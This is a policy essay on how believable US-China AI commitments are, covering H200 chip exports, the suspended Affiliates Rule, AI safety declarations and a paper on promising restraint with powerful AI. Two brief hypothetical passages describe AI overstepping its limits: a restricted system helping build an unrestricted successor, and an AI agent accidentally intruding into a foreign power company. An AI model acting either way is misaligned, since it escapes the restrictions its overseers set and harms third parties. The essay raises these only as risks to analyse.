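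All this research concerns threats, whereas most AI diplomacy consists of promises to hold back. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite a 2025 survey experiment in which audience costs made assurances credible too. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. That doubt applies strongly to chips, because a president who broke a promise by ending AI chip sales to China would probably gain support at home. Any punishment would have to come from allies, the companies that lost sales, or Chinese retaliation.

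Formal promises may be more believable, but governments still make many informal ones. Charles Lipson argues in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that they do so because informal agreements are quicker to make, easier to change, less visible, and don't need ratification. Governments use treaties partly because a treaty puts their reputation more plainly at stake. But a US president who can't get 67 senators to support a treaty has to use an informal text however sincere he is, so a foreign government would often be wrong to read one as a sign of weak intentions.

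### Nvidia's H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, and that 25% would go to the US government. He had clear authority over the export licences but no obvious authority to take the money, because the Export Control Reform Act provides that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The same problem arose in August 2025, when Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips sold in China. Weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payments.

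Commerce put the promise to allow sales into the regulations on 15 January 2026, less than six weeks after the announcement. The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is much more cautious than the president's post. Officials had previously reviewed applications for such chips with a presumption that they would refuse. They now consider each application on its merits if the exporter shows that:

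- the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X
- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and factories will not divert capacity from them
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the shipments of that product to American users
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely
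- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from the shipment in the United States

BIS did not promise anyone a licence. It removed the presumption of refusal in a final rule without public comment, and it can restore the presumption the same way. It also kept the presumption for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

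None of the conditions requires a payment. The president imposed the charge separately, in a proclamation of 14 January under a 1962 trade law that lets him tax imports on national security grounds. It put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, including the H200, and exempted chips for use in American data centres. The H200 is made in Taiwan, but BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States and required testing there. An H200 bound for China therefore has to enter the United States first, which triggers the tariff.

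The arrangement avoids the ban on licence fees, since an import tariff is not a fee on an application. It is more exposed to the ban on export taxes, because a tariff that spares chips staying in the country falls mainly on those leaving it. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods for working as an export tax. But the company paying the tariff wants the licences, so it has little reason to sue while the sales continue. The tariff also doesn't guarantee the government 25% of the sale price, because customs officers charge it on the declared value at import. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it for $27,000, the government would collect $5,000 rather than $6,750. (Both prices are hypothetical.)

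The president's announcement therefore became law in substance, although the money came by a different route from the one he suggested. Beijing then declined much of the offer. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officers had instructions not to let the H200 in. In July, BIS head Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

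Beijing loosened its block that summer but did not lift it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), but most of those chips have to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that many of the chips would go to Hong Kong, which cannot power them.

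Caixin reported in August that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue (*英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%*, 2026). Nvidia's forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described "a paucity of orders".

Beijing had reason to distrust the offer. In April 2025 the United States had blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier American limits, and it reversed that decision in the summer. A Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 would depend on a policy that Washington could change suddenly. Beijing also wants its own chip industry to succeed, so it would have had a motive to limit imports even if it fully trusted the United States. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these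 motives. Either way, the American promise was worth much less to Chinese buyers than the announcement implied, because Beijing also had to permit the purchases.

### A one-year stay and what happened when it ended

The Affiliates Rule is a better test of whether a summit promise can last. The rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, covered any business at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies on the Entity List, the American export blacklist. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The American and Chinese presidents met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each side agreed to suspend its new controls.

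The American account, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), describes China's concessions in two ways. In the opening summary, China had committed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but in the detailed list it would "suspend" the October controls and issue general licences. The American concession was precise, a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025.

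BIS did this in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), which removed the rule's changes from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and reinstated them from 10 November 2026. The rule would return automatically unless officials acted. BIS estimated that the suspension would save companies 245 licence applications over the year. That is a small number, but companies also avoided the larger job of tracing who owned their customers.

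For Beijing, the automatic return made the promise clear but also limited it. American officials could not withdraw the concession during the year without publishing a new rule. It would then end without further action, so the United States kept its leverage for the next negotiation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal effect on the Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Bessent announced that the truce would run to 10 January 2027 | None |
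| 5 November | BIS filed the extension | None yet |
| 9 November | The extension took effect, and China extended its own suspensions | Suspended for two more months |
| 10 November | The rule would have returned without the extension | Still suspended |

For more than six weeks, exporters therefore had an announced extension but a legal text that still ended the suspension in November. Bessent's announcement proved accurate. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, notes that he did not commit to a broader deal by the new deadline. He also said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods. China welcomed the extension as a source of stability, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports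 China's matching extension on 9 November.

It is slightly unclear whether the extended suspension covers 10 January 2027 itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary extends the suspension "through" that date, but the operative text stays the amendments "until" that date. An exporter with a shipment due on 10 January would be wise to send it earlier.

The United States kept this promise, probably because China could respond to a breach within days by reviving its rare earth controls. Each government held something the other needed, so neither had to trust the other's good intentions. The promise covered one rule and was not a general pause in technology restrictions, so the United States could still tighten other controls. It did so when its new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

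### Declarations on AI safety

International statements on AI safety are less precise than either of these promises, and no court can enforce them. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. They agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to study the risks together and meet again, but did not promise to regulate anyone.

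At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from a wider group of countries, not including China, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing such risks before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

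Governments and companies did some of what they had said they would do. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, an international panel of scientists wrote a report on AI risks, and the institutes formed a network. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks just before the Paris summit of February 2025, while some other signatories published nothing. The ministers never produced their shared thresholds.

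Two changes of government then tested the declarations. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024 and kept the testing institute, but later changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Britain and the Trump administration both refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security and competition, but the centre kept testing models. The institutes, which had staff and budgets, survived better than the declarations' shared language.

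The most specific statement concerned nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office, President Biden met President Xi in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the leaders signed nothing. Both sides gave up little by making the statement, because neither is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. The following month Congress included a similar principle for American forces in its annual defence act, so the American half of the understanding has some backing in a law that a new president cannot revoke alone.

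Talks between the United States and China became more frequent in 2026, and President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government explicitly mentioned the technology competition in its account of the meeting. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* assesses the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that the meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

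In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This announcement is better than most because both sides made it, and anyone can later ask whether the channel exists and who answers it.

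The claim that followed the November meeting in Shenzhen is much harder to assess. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary described the agreement in two ways in a television interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

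If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the general's involvement satisfies the narrower version, but the drones' choices violate the broader one. The narrower version would change little, since humans already launch major operations. The broader one would go beyond the Pentagon's current policy, which requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. It would also be awkward for the Pentagon, which had tried nine months earlier to make Anthropic drop its limit on autonomous weapons.

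Bessent also does not run the armed forces. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which carries Xinhua's report of the meeting, leads with Xi's call for stable relations rather than with AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported warmth between the leaders but no settlement of the disputes over chips. Until both governments publish the same words, a third country should treat the claim only as evidence of American interest in the subject. Since 2023, American law has required the State Department to send Congress, with some exceptions, the text of significant non-binding instruments as well as binding ones, so a written version of the understanding may surface that way if one exists.

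| Commitment | Form | What followed | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed by 28 countries and the EU; not binding | Testing institutes, a scientific report, more summits | Institutes survived under new names; the US and Britain refused to sign the Paris text |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed; not binding | No shared risk thresholds | Paris summit did not take them up |
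| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Voluntary promises by 16 companies | Some published frameworks, others did not | Not directly affected |
| Biden–Xi on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Parallel accounts by each government; not binding | Similar principle in a US defence act | The US statute remains |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Announced by both governments; not binding | Talks to set it up | Not yet tested |
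| US–China on military AI, November 2026 | Described by the US Treasury Secretary | Nothing yet | Not yet tested |

### Making a promise about powerful AI believable

All these promises concern things a government could reverse without upsetting the world order. Patell and Guest consider a much harder one, in which the United States might gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, with AI so far ahead of everyone else's that it could overwhelm its rivals' defences. A rival that feared this might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince such a rival that it would not use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival, a strategy they call restraint.

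Another government's promises on AI are especially hard to rely on for two reasons. First, a penalty that looks heavy today might not deter a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Second, the president who makes the promise may not be the one in office when the country gains that advantage, and having it may change anyone's mind.

Their case for trying anyway rests on the rival's uncertainty. Suppose a rival would go to war if it put the chance of being overwhelmed above 10%. That chance is the product of the chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States gets it, and that the United States then uses it.

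| What the rival believes | Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the US gets it | War is avoided if the chance that the US would use it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of both | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Even odds on both | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Sceptical that it is possible | 30% | 50% | 67% |

A rival that doubts AI will give anyone a decisive advantage needs little reassurance, so modest steps could be enough. But if rapid progress in AI convinces it that such an advantage is coming, a promise that satisfied it last year is no longer enough, even though nobody has broken it.

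Patell and Guest examine the four types of costly signal and find that most work poorly. Spending money in advance or in instalments fails, as in the investment game, because the bluffer has more to gain. Public pledges rely on voters and foreign governments to punish a breach, but voters may not mind one and foreign governments may no longer be able to punish it. The most promising type is the refundable deposit, such as assets held in escrow.

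Escrow has practical problems. If the United States gets its money back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack. One proposed alternative is to keep a large stock of AI chips in a country outside American control, where Americans could use them remotely for ordinary work but would lose them if the United States broke its promise. The amount is also hard to set. Suppose the United States placed assets worth 5% of its annual output in escrow and AI made its economy grow by 20% a year. After ten years output would have grown about sixfold, and the same assets would be worth 0.8% of it. The deposit would therefore have to grow with the economy. A country strong enough to overwhelm a rival might also be able to seize the chips, although it would have to do both at once.

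The alternative is to remove the option of breaking the promise, using what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. The United States could build AI systems that lack dangerous military abilities, or that refuse to use them against other countries no matter who gives the order. Rivals who were sure of this would not need to trust the United States, but they could hardly be sure. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify the systems it knew about and establish that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that engineers could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the restriction.

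Measured by who could undo them, the nearer-term proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who could undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | The president, in a speech | Voters may not care |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set how models should behave | The companies that write them, perhaps under government pressure | Models do not always follow them |
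| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | The president | Officials leave |
| Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Congress, by a new statute | An attack by machines might fall outside the definition |
| Chips in escrow abroad | The United States, by force | The deposit may become trivial |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Engineers, if they can remove the limit | Hard to build and to verify |

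The statute on consulting Congress is the most practical of these, because it would bind later presidents and needs no new technology. Whether it worked would depend on its wording. Patell and Guest note that an earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run strike could fall outside that definition, since it could end within an hour and involve no soldiers. Covert action is another gap, because the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress and keep it limited.

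Current American policy conflicts with several of the other proposals. Writing restrictions into models is difficult for the American government because the Pentagon excluded a supplier partly for having a model that refused some requests. Placing chips in a country beyond American control is just as difficult because Washington has begun to require licences for sales to Singapore. Patell and Guest also warn that some signals could backfire, because a new policy on AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are close. They reasonably claim only that several measures together might be enough, and that the most ambitious ones are far outside what Washington would now consider. The paper is more useful as an explanation of why promises about very powerful AI are hard to believe than as a programme that a government could adopt next year.

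### Why informal commitments are still worth having

The record of arms control suggests that governments should not ignore every promise made outside a treaty or a published rule. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban crisis of 1962, and the missiles were gone the following spring. The United States never ratified the SALT II treaty of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons, yet it and the Soviet Union kept broadly to the treaty's main limits through the change from Carter to Reagan, until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. In both cases each side could see roughly what the other was doing and had its own reasons to keep the bargain.

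Informal promises work less well when cheating is hard to see. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets. The security firm FireEye found fewer Chinese intrusions the next year, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by late 2018 an American intelligence official had publicly said that China was breaking it. Promises about how a country trains or uses AI look more like this case than like the missiles in Turkey, because outsiders can't count models by satellite.

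Informal talks can still produce useful things besides promises. According to Patell and Guest, diplomacy not only reassures rivals but also lets a government find out whether they believe it, shows where interests overlap, and gives officials a chance to negotiate stronger commitments. Regular contact also helps a government keep track of changing intentions, since each meeting gives fresh evidence about the people now in charge. Patell and Guest still class private assurances as cheap talk and advise against relying on them alone.

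Government statements about an incident channel are easier to believe because both sides want the same thing from it. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that it was not an attack. Both would benefit from the call even if they didn't trust each other about chips or Taiwan. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for the same reason in 1963, with a short memorandum, and it has outlasted many treaties.

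Informal commitments do harm when a government treats them as protection and stops preparing. A country that cut its spending on defence against AI-enabled attacks because of one minister's interview would be taking the same risk as exporters who relied on a press release, but no limitation period would end it. A government can lower that risk by asking for specifics that an insincere partner would be reluctant to provide, such as the name of the office that will answer the line, a date for the first test call, or a published text in both languages. President Trump and President Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, a few weeks before the truce ends.
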